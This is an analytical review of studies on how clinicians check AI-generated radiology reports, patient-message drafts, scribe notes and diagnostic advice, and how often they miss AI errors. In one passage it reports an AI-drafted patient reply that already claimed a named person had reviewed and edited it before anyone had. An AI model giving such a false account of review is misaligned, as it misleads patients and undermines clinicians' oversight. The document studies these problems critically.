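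### Edits that lowered the score

The AI alone reached a kappa of 0.81 on these X-rays. A reader who approved every prefilled entry would have scored the same, so on balance the readers' edits moved the reports away from the experts' verdicts. Khoobi and colleagues take the gap between the AI's 0.81 and the readers' 0.71 as a sign that readers engaged critically with the template. They also liken it to algorithm aversion, in which people override even correct advice because it comes from a machine.

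The instructions encouraged distrust of the model, which the researchers described to readers as a "work in progress" that agreed well with experts but could make mistakes. Six of the eight readers reported low trust in it afterwards. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, first saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the AI. A hospital that introduces its software as a validated product may see fewer edits, both harmful and useful, than the Aachen researchers did.

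Part of the gap may also reflect local grading habits rather than diagnostic skill. The AI had learned from about 120,000 X-rays that the hospital's own radiologists had graded in routine work, so it may have picked up where they draw the line between "mild" and "moderate", which a medical student would not know. Changing a grade by one step could then lower a reader's score without much harm to a patient.

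Khoobi and colleagues did not report how many of the AI's wrong entries the readers kept, and this number can't be calculated from the kappa scores. Each reader approved or changed 280 entries. Suppose the AI got 40 of them wrong. A reader who fixed 30 of those but made 50 correct entries wrong would finish with 60 errors, the same total as a reader who fixed none and made 20 correct entries wrong. Only the first reader would be a useful check on the AI, despite changing too many correct entries. Telling the two apart requires the AI's entry, the reader's entry and the experts' verdict for each field. The researchers had all three, but the published counts cover only the finished reports.

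Without AI, the scores of novices and more experienced readers differed by 0.12 on the preset template. With AI, both groups scored 0.71, although the more experienced readers had reported about 60 times as many X-rays. A hospital that judged its reviewers by the accuracy of their AI-assisted reports would have seen no difference between the groups, and would have learned little about who could cope when the AI was wrong.

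Eye tracking gives some reason to worry about the novices. The time they spent looking at each X-ray fell by almost half when the AI filled in the template, though with only four people the drop could have been due to chance. The more experienced readers' viewing times barely changed. The researchers call the shorter times more efficient, but as with Gommers's radiologists, that is true only when the AI is right.

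With both versions of the template, readers also looked more at the regions it covered and less at the tips of the lungs and the structures outside the heart and lungs. The template had no field for a pneumothorax (air that has leaked out of the lung into the chest) or a broken rib, so readers lost no points for missing either.

### Drafts with planted errors

A draft report written in sentences is harder to check than eight drop-down lists. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra et al., 2024) describes an early pilot in which one board-certified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader edited a draft for half of the scans and a standard template describing a normal chest for the other half. The researchers simulated the drafts by having the language model GPT-4 insert the findings from each patient's original report into the normal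 template. In half the cases, they also had it introduce one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding.

The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the normal template to 435 with the AI draft. An independent radiologist checked the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in those that began as AI drafts and 0.38 in the others. That is about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

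Acosta and colleagues did not count how many planted errors survived. About 15 of the 30 AI-assisted reports should have started from a draft with at least one planted error, and only about 8 significant errors of any origin remained. The readers therefore probably removed many of the planted errors, unless most were too minor for the checker to count.

The averages could be similar even if the flawed drafts caused extra errors, because the accurate drafts could have prevented others. Half the drafts carried the original radiologist's findings with no planted errors, so a reader who simply signed them would have produced a good report, whereas readers with the normal template had to find everything themselves. The researchers also compared each kind of draft separately with the normal template and found no significant difference, but with so few reports they could have detected only a very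 large effect.

The display also made some errors easier to catch than others. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. An invented nodule would therefore have appeared in color, while a deleted one was replaced by a normal sentence with no highlighting. A count of the remaining errors by type would have been more useful than the overall average.

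The time saving is less certain than the headline figure makes it seem. One reader's median time fell from 678 to 356 seconds, but the other two readers' medians fell by only 42 and 25 seconds, and one of those two took longer on average. Four members of the research team also worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

### Draft reports in daily use

Northwestern Medicine, a health system in the Chicago area, put AI drafts into routine use between November 2023 and April 2024. Its software produced a draft for each X-ray within seconds. Radiologists could open the draft as a template in their usual reporting program, and it became the default only when they opened it. Other hospitals have used cruder arrangements, such as the one in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, where radiologists copied the draft from one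 system and pasted it into another before editing it.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), compared 11,980 Northwestern reports written with an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they first used the tool. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists without access to the drafts did not speed up over the same period, which is evidence against a general change at the hospitals as the cause. But the study did not assign drafts at random, and radiologists may have used them more often for simple cases.

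Radiologists typically added, deleted or replaced a number of words equal to 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays, so they were not just signing whatever appeared. But the number of words changed is a poor measure of how carefully they checked the drafts. Removing "no" from "no pneumothorax" reverses the diagnosis with a one-word edit, and a radiologist can rewrite half a draft in her preferred style and still leave a false statement in place.

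Two measures suggested that quality did not fall. Colleagues who didn't know which reports had involved AI rated 400 reports from each group and scored the two groups about equally for clinical accuracy. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. Neither measure would detect a small increase in serious errors. Corrections depend on someone noticing the mistake, and the ratings covered too few reports. If the rate of serious errors had risen from 2% to 3%, the reviewers would have seen about 12 in 400 reports instead of 8. They could not have distinguished that difference from chance, particularly as they agreed unanimously on only 61% of reports.

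Huang and colleagues also did not report how often radiologists signed reports that kept an error from the draft. Another part of their study shows how such errors can go uncounted. They tested in the background, without alerting anyone, whether the AI's drafts could identify urgent, unexpected pneumothoraxes. The system flagged 24 of the 33 such cases in the signed reports, a sensitivity of 73%. In the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The test treated the signed report as correct, so a pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist missed counted as a correct negative. If the radiologist had worked from the draft, accepting such an error would have given the AI a better score than correcting it.

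Later evaluations have been larger. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025) describes a follow-up at Northwestern that covered 52,230 CT scans. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a review, announced by Aidoc, of more than 20,000 CT and X-ray cases. The outside specialists in that review did not know which reports had used First Read, which Aidoc still calls investigational. Reviews of that size can detect smaller changes in the quality of signed reports, but they can't show whether a good report resulted from a good draft or from careful checking.

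### When radiologists accept more drafts

Hospitals can easily count how often radiologists sign a draft without changing it. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Mass General Brigham in Boston, and colleagues tracked this in *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* (2025). Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches, and a research model drafted a report for each X-ray. Over the course of the batches, the share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and the average time per X-ray fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

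According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the researchers interpreted the rise as a sign of growing confidence in the AI. They cautioned that the rise did not necessarily affect accuracy, and called for studies of whether long exposure changes what radiologists are willing to accept.

The increase is about six untouched drafts in every hundred. The acceptance rate would be 60.2% whether radiologists had stopped rewording drafts that were already correct, which would save time without harming patients, or had stopped correcting drafts that were wrong, which would give six more patients in every hundred a faulty report.

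The acceptance rate could also rise because the mix of cases changes. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. Given that gap, the share of normal X-rays would have had to rise by about 34 percentage points between the first batch and the last to explain the whole increase. That seems unlikely, but a hospital tracking its own acceptance rate over months could easily see a smaller shift in its cases as wards open and seasons change.

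It is also unclear what a good acceptance rate would be, because radiologists don't accept all of each other's reports either. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. A panel in South Korea found more than 85% of another model's reports acceptable, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. Calling a report acceptable is a looser test than signing it unchanged, so these figures don't set a target for the Boston readers. They suggest that many edits are matters of taste, and that a rate close to 100% would be a warning. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Hong estimates that 15–20% of generated reports contain invented or unsupported statements. If that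 held for a hospital's software, radiologists who accepted 90% of its drafts unchanged would necessarily be signing some of those statements.

Faster reading is also hard to interpret. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays in routine work, for two months with AI results and two months without. The software detected abnormalities but did not draft reports. When it found nothing abnormal, the radiologists took 10.8 seconds, compared with 13.1 without AI. When it flagged something, they took as long as they did without it. They may have learned that a clear result from this software was usually right. But the X-rays they read faster also included any on which the software had missed disease, and Taib's mammogram readers had done worst on such cases.

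A separate experiment by Hong and colleagues is more informative, because it included readings without AI. Five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from a different model, and the drafts saved them an average of 14 seconds per image, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* reports that, with drafts, the range of the five radiologists' sensitivity narrowed from 54.2–80.7% to 71.1–80.8%, and the range of their specificity from 84.9–93.4% to 85.2–87.3%.

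The least sensitive reader must therefore have gained at least 17 percentage points in sensitivity, and the most specific reader must have lost at least 6 in specificity. They may well have been the same person, one who was slow to call an X-ray abnormal. For that reader, the gain in sensitivity was probably worth the loss in specificity. But the drafts also made five rather different radiologists perform more alike. A hospital that relies on a second radiologist to catch the first one's mistakes would lose some of that protection if both worked from the same draft.

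To tell whether radiologists are learning when to rely on the software or just checking it less carefully, a hospital would need to know which of the accepted drafts were wrong. If they are learning, they should accept more of the correct drafts over time and keep correcting the faulty ones, whereas if their attention is slipping, they will accept more of both. An independent radiologist who hasn't seen the drafts could read a random sample of the X-rays from the first and sixth months, including plenty on which the draft reported nothing wrong. The signed report can't replace this reading because it would not reveal a pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist had missed.

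Data on what radiologists change in the drafts would also help, and would take less work to collect. Northwestern's system stores each draft alongside the signed report, so its researchers could separate changes to findings from changes to wording only. It would be reassuring if only the wording changes became less frequent, but if radiologists corrected fewer findings, either the drafts had improved or radiologists had stopped checking them, and the hospital would still need the independent readings to know which.

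## Drafted patient messages and visit notes

Doctors and nurses now get AI drafts of their replies to patients' messages and of their notes on office visits. They can check a reply against the patient's message and chart, much as a radiologist can check a drafted report against the scan. A visit note is harder to check because the conversation it describes is over.

### How a draft reaches the inbox

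Most American health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic. More than 100 health systems now use AI to help with replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

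Stanford Medicine ran an early five-week pilot of AI-drafted replies in 2023, which *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes. Epic's software used one language model to sort each incoming message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. The category determined the instructions for a second model, GPT-4, which also received the message, a few details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. GPT-4 then drafted a reply without the clinician having to request one.

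The clinician saw the message and the draft together, with two options, "start with draft" and "start blank reply". Neither was a default, because the clinician had to click one or the other to reply. The draft became the default only after the clinician picked it. If the software had put the draft straight into the reply box, a clinician who wanted to start afresh would have had to delete it, and one in a hurry could have sent it without choosing to use it.

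Clinicians who start from a blank reply may still be influenced by the draft, though, because they may already have read it. One Stanford clinician complained of having to read each draft to check whether it was appropriate before starting on the patient's request. A draft that treated a symptom as minor could anchor the clinician's reply, even though the system would log that reply as written from scratch.

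### Four faulty drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues ran a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, to test whether physicians correct faulty drafts. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send".

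Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four.

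Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, four to eight must have edited the draft and still left the error in. As with the rewritten radiology reports, editing a draft doesn't necessarily mean the physician checked it.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. But 19 of the 20 had sent at least one faulty draft, including at least 14 of the 15 who believed the drafts were safe. A hospital would therefore learn very little about the drafts' safety by asking its doctors.

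No group of physicians answered the same messages without drafts, so the study has no unaided baseline. This matters more for some errors than for others. Few physicians typing their own reply would have made the same typo in the drug's name, so the draft probably caused nearly all of those misses. But a physician who hadn't kept up with vaccination guidance might have given the same outdated advice unaided. A baseline would help most in the ketoacidosis case. Medical Economics calls the child's signs "textbook", which suggests that many physicians would have recognized them without a draft, though an unknown number would still have missed them.

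Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but the study did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so its results can't confirm it. As with Dratsch's radiologists, the physicians could catch a larger or smaller share of the faulty drafts in daily work than in the experiment.

### Oncologists who kept the draft's content

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, collected replies written with and without AI drafts. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, they used GPT-4 to generate 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a medical history and a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited these for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages without drafts, as they would in their own practice, and then edited GPT-4's drafts until the replies were fit to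 send. Each oncologist handled 26 messages in each stage.

The replies written by hand averaged 34 words. The drafts averaged 169 words, and after editing they still averaged 160.

Physicians who had not written any of the replies then recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained. The content of the edited replies was statistically indistinguishable from that of the drafts and clearly different from that of the replies the oncologists wrote unaided. Compared with the unaided replies, the drafts contained more education, self-care advice and instructions about what to do if things changed. They less often included instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, or a statement of what the doctor would do next.

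Some of this shift may have been good for patients. An oncologist who has no time to write three paragraphs of explanation may be glad to send ones that are already drafted. Losing instructions to come in is more concerning, because they are the decision the patient is waiting for. Chen and colleagues conclude that the physicians may have adopted the model's assessment rather than just its wording. But their test compared the overall mix of content, so it doesn't establish that any particular oncologist left out an instruction they would otherwise have given.

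The oncologists also agreed more with each other on clinical content when they used drafts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.10 when they wrote by hand to 0.52 with drafts. Chen and colleagues count greater consistency as a possible benefit, and 0.10 is poor agreement. But two doctors who edit the same draft will tend to agree whether or not it is right.

The oncologists judged that the drafts risked severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey the urgency, and errors of medical knowledge were less common. These ratings describe unedited drafts, so they are not an estimate of how many dangerous replies would reach patients. They also include only the dangers that the oncologists noticed while answering survey questions about harm, which clinicians don't get when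 they answer messages in an ordinary inbox.

### Drafts that clinicians ignore

In real inboxes, clinicians don't use most drafts. At Stanford, the 162 clinicians in the pilot used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them. That average counts each clinician equally, regardless of how many messages they answered. Across all replies, clinicians started from the draft about 14% of the time. Clinical pharmacists used the largest share of their drafts, at 44%, while primary care physicians and similar practitioners used 15%.

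Other hospitals had similar results. In the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians at one hospital used 12% of drafts and those at another used 17.5%. Use at the second hospital rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that also included nurses. In the same study, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also describes low adoption in live pilots and a "near-universal" need for edits.

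Biro's physicians, by contrast, sent faulty drafts unedited 35–45% of the time. Part of the gap arises because they worked from a draft for every message, whereas clinicians in a live inbox could ignore drafts they disliked, and those ignored drafts may still have been counted. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, and clinicians used 17.5% of them, then about one in seven of the drafts they used went out almost as written. That rate is still well below Biro's, but it is much less reassuring than 2.6%.

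In the Stanford pilot, the average time to read and answer a message did not change significantly. Clinicians nevertheless reported less mental workload and exhaustion afterward, although fewer than half of them completed both surveys. In a University of California San Diego trial that Hu and colleagues summarize, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, however, gives an example of a physician shortening a draft from 103 words to 59. Before anyone had reviewed or edited that draft, it already ended with a statement that a named person had done both.

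*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients need. The researchers had several models draft replies to messages that clinicians had also answered, then used another model to match each sentence of the clinician's reply with the draft. No clinician edited the drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the hospital did not use the models on live messages.

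With the best commercial model, about 20% of the draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 43% of that reply. The researchers combine the two figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. So the best model's draft was about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's was, and much of the editing would reflect differences between clinicians rather than AI mistakes.

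Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions did so in only 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A clinician who approves the AI's draft sends a plausible answer without getting the information that might have changed it.

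The 26% estimate assumes that clinicians edit a draft until it contains what they would have written unaided. Chen's oncologists did not do this. They cut their drafts by an average of nine words, although the replies they wrote themselves were 135 words shorter than the drafts. Seegmiller's method therefore measures the work needed to undo the draft's influence, and clinicians who accept some of that influence will do less.

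Clinicians can use few AI drafts and still trust those drafts too much. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies, 50 of them with a serious error, and clinicians start from 200. If they don't notice the errors when choosing, about ten of those 200 will be faulty. If they then miss two-thirds of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, they will send six or seven faulty replies. In the hospital's records, ignoring 80% of the drafts would look like healthy skepticism, even though clinicians caught only a third of the errors in the drafts they used.

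Clinicians might do better than this by discarding drafts they can see are wrong, but the comments from Stanford suggest that they often reject drafts for other reasons. There were 14 negative comments about tone and eight about length, compared with five about accuracy. Clinicians who judge drafts by tone and length could miss a warm, brief one that wrongly attributes symptoms of ketoacidosis to a stomach bug.

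Uptake will probably rise as the drafts improve. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic's tool averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while those from two hospital-managed systems averaged 4.27 and 4.39 and seemed to need less editing. In the example above, if a better model halved the faulty drafts to 25 but clinicians started from 400 drafts instead of 200, they would still start from ten faulty ones, and would send fewer errors only if they caught more of them.

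### Errors in drafted visit notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor edits and signs. Most published error counts are of errors in the drafts.

At UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and checked 356 of the drafts for errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the drafts left out something the physician would have included. The scribe made something up in 11.5% of them and wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation in 9.3%. Most of the errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which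 the physician had not proposed, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

The true rate could be higher, because the count came from the same physicians whose vigilance is in question. They typically checked a draft from memory about four hours after the visit. If a physician had forgotten that a patient mentioned weight loss, a draft that left it out would have looked complete.

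Checking an AI scribe's note independently requires a recording or a scripted visit. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead, and the scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. A doctor could easily overlook that error because the splint did come up in the conversation. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that, in a study of five standardized cases from the Veterans Health Administration, notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower for quality than notes by human note takers.

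### Errors that stay in signed notes

There is much less evidence on what doctors leave in the notes they sign. The clearest comparison of drafts with finished notes is a small study of emergency discharge notes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the false procedures, but the least experienced one left them in.

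The same physicians had also written notes by hand, which gave the researchers a baseline for the omissions. In 21 of 36 handwritten notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item as the AI. The researchers infer that most of these items were not very important. But the other 15 notes included the item, so physicians who signed the AI draft unedited would sometimes have left out something they would otherwise have written.

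One fabrication is far too few to estimate a catch rate. Five out of six is better than Biro's physicians did, perhaps because doctors remember whether they put on a splint but have to diagnose ketoacidosis from its signs. Nobody has compared the two kinds of error directly.

The UC Davis researchers had data on editing but did not count errors in signed notes. Physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited and typically changed 9% of the words. If unedited notes were as likely as others to contain a serious error, about 0.8% of all notes would have entered the record unedited and with a serious error. The actual share of signed notes with a serious error could be lower if physicians left only the good drafts unedited, or higher if they also missed errors in notes they edited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, and it seems unlikely that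 their drafts differed that much in quality.

Doctors do correct some facts in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analyzes 200 visits and finds that clinicians most often changed orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and changed style much less often (7.2%). In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny from billing departments and lawyers reported putting more effort into corrections. Both findings suggest that doctors don't simply sign whatever the scribe produces. But edits show only the errors that doctors noticed, and clinicians who made many corrections may still have missed many others.

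*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports a much larger effect of human review on an older technology, speech recognition, where it reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition types out what the doctor dictates, so a wrong word usually produces a sentence that the doctor never said and that may not make sense. An AI scribe writes its own summary, and its mistakes can read as well as the rest of the note. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot. There is no good reason to expect a similar reduction for AI scribes.

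Some errors do get through. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Such reports can't show how often this happens without a count of the notes that doctors checked.

An error in a signed note can also spread to later drafts. At Stanford, the model that drafted replies to patients received the note from the last clinic visit. If a doctor signs a note that wrongly records diabetes, the model may draft the next message as if the patient has diabetes, and a clinician who checks that draft against the chart will find the diagnosis there.

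## Wrong diagnostic advice from language models

Software that suggests a BI-RADS grade gives the radiologist no reasons for it, but a language model asked about a patient usually gives a diagnosis, the findings that fit it and a proposed next test. These reasons can help a doctor catch a mistake, because the doctor can check them. If the model bases a diagnosis of pneumonia partly on a fever and the chart records a normal temperature, the doctor has grounds to doubt the rest of the argument.

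A language model can persuade a doctor of a wrong diagnosis by giving reasons as fluent as those it would give for a right one. Every fact in those reasons may be true, since many symptoms fit several diseases. Dinner and colleagues proposed that people keep defaults partly because supporting reasons come to mind first. If so, a written rationale supplies those reasons to the doctor. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

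### A trial with planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested the effect of wrong written advice in the first of two randomized trials, published in NEJM AI in 2026. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, along with conventional reference sources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half the physicians, while the other half got recommendations without planted errors.

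| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap runs from 9.1 to 18.9. An earlier preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave a slightly wider one, from 8.3 to 19.7.

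The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what that difference would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, chance can easily put the stronger ones in one group. Since the gap widened after adjustment, the physicians with flawed advice would probably have scored slightly higher than the others if both groups had received the same advice. The change from 11.6 to 14.0 is well within the margin of error.

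Both figures understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they average over all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the adjusted gap on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted GPT-4o. The others couldn't be misled by advice they hadn't read, so the loss among those who read it was probably even larger.

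The two rows of the table are not independent. In the scoring scheme on the trial's registry record, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points and the three proposed next steps earned at most one point each. The reasoning score therefore mostly reflects whether the physician named the right disease, and gives little separate information about how well they reasoned. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), allotted the top diagnosis at most two points.

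According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers intended the errors to be subtle but detectable by a trained doctor. The physicians evidently missed some despite their training. The training may still have helped, but the trial can't show by how much because all the physicians had received it.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so, like Dratsch's mammography experiment, it can't separate the harm done by the planted errors from the loss of helpful advice.

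### Whether the machine makes a difference

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in NEJM AI in 2026. They thought the result looked like the ordinary effect of inaccurate information on reasoning, rather than something specific to machines. Both groups in Qazi's trial had advice from the same model, and the groups differed only in whether some of it was wrong. The trial is therefore good evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors. Calling the result automation bias assumes that the machine matters, but the trial can't show that doctors would have resisted the same advice from a colleague.

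Wrong suggestions from people don't always mislead. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) had Dutch medical interns diagnose six fictional patients from referral letters. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two gave only the main complaint. The 39 interns in the main analysis averaged 0.51 out of 1 with a wrong suggestion and 0.46 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a patient with a twisted ovary, 2 of 15 interns made the correct diagnosis when the letter suggested appendicitis, and 2 of 12 did when it made no suggestion.

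The interns listed fewer possible diagnoses when the letters suggested one. They averaged 1.85 without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. This could affect a real patient's later care, because a doctor who never considered a disease is slower to think of it when the treatment fails.

Comparing Staal's results with Qazi's can't isolate the effect of advice coming from an AI. The interns were less experienced, the cases were different, and a referral letter that mentions appendicitis gives less supporting argument than GPT-4o's advice. A fair test would give physicians the same wrong advice on the same cases, telling a random half that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from a colleague. A third group with no advice would show how much harm the advice did under each label. If accuracy fell equally under both labels, Zwaan and her co-authors would be right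 about the effect of the source.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run a similar experiment, but with chest X-rays and without a no-advice group. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, and showed each of them eight cases with diagnostic advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. People wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system and half from an experienced radiologist.

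Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but the source label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong.

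The label could still have an effect despite the lack of a significant difference, because each physician saw only two wrong suggestions and the margins of error allow for a fairly large effect. But a hiring experiment that included a no-advice baseline found a similar pattern. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 370 students assessed job applicants' résumés. They scored 68.2% with no advice, 72.7% with correct advice and 57.6% with incorrect advice, so incorrect advice lowered scores by about 11 points and correct advice raised them by about 5. Overall, students who thought the advice came from a human scored 70.4%, and those who thought it came from an AI scored 67.4%. The order was reversed in a companion experiment, where students scored 67.0% with human advice and 68.1% with AI advice.

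Labeling advice as AI or human sometimes matters when the advice is right. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested only correct advice and found that physicians were most accurate when they believed it came from an AI and it included marks on the image. Those physicians also rated AI advice above human advice, while the radiologists in Gaube's study rated it below. Psychiatrists in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* generally preferred information they thought came from another psychiatrist, but had no such preference when treatment recommendations were wrong. Doctors' opinions of AI advice seem to vary with the specialty and the task, and they poorly predict whether doctors will follow it.

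On present evidence, Zwaan and her co-authors are probably right that a colleague's wrong suggestion can mislead a doctor as easily as an AI's. But a test that changes only the label on the advice measures the effect of people's beliefs about its source. Language models could still mislead doctors more than colleagues do if they write more convincing reasons for wrong diagnoses. Humans wrote all the advice in Gaube's experiment, so it leaves this possibility open. Testing it would require wrong advice written by doctors and by models, all shown under the same label.

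The dispute over which theory explains the error matters less to someone running a review than to a psychologist. Whichever theory is right, a wrong diagnosis harms the patient in the same way once a doctor approves it, and the hospital still has to count how many wrong diagnoses doctors approve.

The dispute has some bearing on the remedy. If doctors follow any plausible suggestion, teaching them to distrust machines may accomplish little, and the radiologists in Gaube's study suggest that people can distrust AI advice and still follow it. Gaube and colleagues also point out that physicians usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can show them a suggestion on every case. Software could therefore cause more errors in total even if each wrong suggestion were no more persuasive than a colleague's.

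### Well-written reasons for wrong answers

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital examined the reasons themselves in a study published in Radiology in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases, including X-rays and several kinds of scan. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, they chose from a list of possible diagnoses, first without help and then with one of two language models, assigned at random. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* credits the written descriptions with the improvement, but the models also differed, so either or both could explain it.

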